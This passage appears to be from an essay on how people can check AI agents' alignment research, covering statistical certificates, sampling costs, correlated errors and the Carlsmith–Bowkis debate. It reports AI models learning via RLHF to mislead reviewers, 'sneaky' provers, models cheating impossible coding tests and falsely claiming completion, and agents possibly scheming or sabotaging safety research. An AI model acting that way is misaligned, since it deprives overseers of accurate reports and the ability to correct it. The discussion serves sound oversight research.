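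*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about attention mechanisms across at most four layers, and only on a synthetic transformer. Other researchers have given up certainty to work at larger scale. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights instead of running examples through it. So far this works for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

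A statistical certificate is more useful to a reviewer now. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, define it as a rule for declaring a claim true that is wrong no more than a chosen share α of the time, whatever is going on inside the model. They proved a minimum for the average number of interventions needed by any certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually:

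interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

D* measures how much information one intervention gives, on average, for telling the real model apart from the most similar model in which the claim is false. With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, the experimenter needs at least about 300 interventions. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. This happens when two networks work differently but behave identically, and the experimenter can only observe their behaviour.

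He and colleagues then tested claims about circuits, such as the claim that some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer, in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of those certified, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered beforehand. Halving the gap between the best set's success rate and the claim's threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

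An agent could attach such a certificate to a circuit claim, and a reviewer would then have much less reason to worry that the result was due to luck. She would still have to trust the code that makes the interventions and the agent's choice of prompts. Even with a perfect proof, she would have to trust somebody to pick the right property to prove. Gross and colleagues' method covers any property that people can specify formally, but nobody has a formal specification of a hidden goal.

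### How much checking people can afford

Most evidence about large models will therefore remain experimental, and people will have to decide how much of it to check. Suppose agents have produced 1,000 artifacts for one safety assessment, and a reviewer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. She would need to check 59 randomly drawn artifacts and find no faults, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 5%. At the 2.2 hours per output that Bai and colleagues measured, this would take about 130 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one person.

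The reviewer would still need to check only 59 artifacts if there were 100,000, which makes sampling attractive when agents work fast. But if even one of the 59 is faulty, she can't give her guarantee. To tolerate one fault, she would have had to decide that in advance and check 93 artifacts, which takes about 205 hours.

The checker also has to notice the faults. In Bai and colleagues' study, people caught only 63% of the known failures, although some of those they missed were debatable. If a checker catches faulty artifacts at that rate, finding no faults in 59 checks shows only that fewer than about 8% of artifacts are faulty.

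Sampling puts an upper limit on the share of faulty artifacts, but a safety judgement may depend on a few particular ones. Suppose ten of the 1,000 artifacts support decisive claims, whose failure would change the overall judgement. A random sample of 59 would include fewer than one of them on average. If each has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People should therefore check every decisive claim, which would take about 22 hours, and sample from the rest.

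The agent shouldn't decide which claims are decisive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider letting an agent pick out the key results so that people have fewer to combine, but point out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which results matter. The reviewer can find the decisive claims herself by asking, for each claim in the overall assessment, whether she would still approve the model if that claim were false. If there are too many claims, she can do this for groups of them.

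### Whether the checkers notice

Agents may also learn to produce errors that people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People had a few minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage, or solutions to programming problems. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. Although nobody had trained the models to mislead, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

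Training can also make work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a weaker model, the verifier, could judge correctly. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and trained the verifier to resist them. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful version's solutions and less accurate with the sneaky version's.

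Both studies used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could tell when people were wrong. Reviewers of a new interpretability finding have no known answer to compare it with. Still, the studies suggest that it matters what developers reward an agent for. An agent rewarded when a reviewer approves its report has a reason to write persuasively. Persuasive writing doesn't help if the reward depends on whether a prediction holds on prompts that a checker chose after the agent made it.

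More recent models still misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own 2026 figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues admit that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

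### How sound results can add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could lead people to deploy a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has five premises:

1. Safety research by agents is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to be accurate, not just reassuring.
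2. Some of the work behind it has no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes, and judge how much these reveal about the real question. They also have to combine results that may share the same weaknesses.
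3. Research that depends on such judgements will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it.
4. Agents' errors will be harder to notice than people's. Training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect, such as calling a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
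5. Other sciences recover from errors because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A wrong safety assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone discovers the error.

They conclude that agents would have to make these difficult judgements well the first time. One approach is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it has without a way to judge the hard tasks. Another is to break a hard judgement into pieces that people can check, but some pieces will still require judgement, and existing methods don't combine them properly when their errors are related.

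Related errors can ruin an assessment even if each result is sound on its own terms. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, an agent has written ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, their combined evidence is much weaker than it looks.

A shared source of error can make a mistaken approval much more likely. Suppose five results each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer's approval is a mistake only if all five are wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. Now suppose all five results come from one sparse autoencoder, and there is a 5% chance that its features don't reflect what the model computes, in which case all five are wrong. The five results then fail together at least 5% of the time, which is at least 5,000 times as often, even though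 each of the five artifacts could still rerun perfectly.

Another 45 results from the same autoencoder would leave the risk at 5%. One further result that doesn't depend on the autoencoder, with its own 10% chance of error, would reduce it to about 0.5%. A reviewer therefore gains more by asking for a different method than for more findings from the same one.

Results can share a weakness because the same agent or copies of it produced them, because the same reviewers approved them, or because they use the same methods and concepts. Some of these weaknesses don't show up even when somebody compares every pair of results. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and result A is wrong if the first lands heads, B is wrong if the second does, and C is wrong if the two match. Any two of these errors are independent. But if A and B are both wrong, C must be wrong too, so all three are wrong a quarter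 of the time instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

Lan and colleagues propose tracking the assumptions behind each claim. This catches shared assumptions that somebody has written down, but not those that the agent and the reviewer both take for granted. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that relationships between results can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become doubtful at once.

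### Can reviewers treat it as ordinary science?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about what people can evaluate. He sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. Some work has a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. In what he calls normal science, reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the data. Their judgements are less exact, but further experiments or mathematics usually settle disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

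Carlsmith classes much of today's safety research, including circuit analysis, as normal science. Researchers can experiment on a model more freely than biologists or physicists can on most of what they study, because they can examine and change its internals and run tests at computer speed. So he expects reviewers to judge agents' empirical work about as well as they judge work in other sciences.

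He also thinks this work could help people judge the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them.

Carlsmith thinks empirical work could still be adequate even though nobody can safely test a model that has a real chance to take over, because people often make confident predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, he can be fairly sure that an acquaintance wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, without ever having handed him one. But this confidence depends on the acquaintance not having faked his good behaviour, and Carlsmith agrees that AI systems subverting the tests is a crucial problem.

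He also accepts that a mistake in a safety case may not allow a second attempt, whereas a mistake in research that makes AI more capable may waste a training run, after which the researchers try again. He adds that combining different kinds of evidence into a risk estimate is partly conceptual work, and that reviewers need higher standards if agents might be sabotaging the research, since peer review in physics or biology hasn't generally had to withstand sabotage.

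Carlsmith's argument is stronger for individual findings. A claim that removing direction v cuts refusals by a stated amount is an ordinary scientific claim that anyone with access to the model can retest. Interpretability researchers already correct some errors this way, as they did with the CausalGym code. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about persuasive errors carries less weight here, because the result of a new test doesn't depend on how convincing the report is. But they are right that tasks that seem clear-cut can involve judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for or whether counting words is a fair way to measure personality.

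Bowkis and colleagues have the better case on the overall assessment, and Carlsmith concedes much of it. No script can test whether 50 findings together justify releasing a model, because the answer depends on how the findings relate to each other and to situations that nobody has observed. Bowkis and colleagues' claim that agents' errors will be harder to notice than people's is still mostly a prediction, but the problem of shared assumptions would arise even if people had done all the research.

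How much this matters depends on whether people could correct a wrong assessment in time. If the supervised pharmacy model orders badly, a shelf runs empty and the developer can withdraw the model. If a system could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed, the reviewer can't wait for such feedback. She should ask for a copy of the combined calculation that she can rerun, set each shared assumption to false in turn, and withhold approval if any single change overturns the result, unless evidence from an unrelated method supports that assumption.
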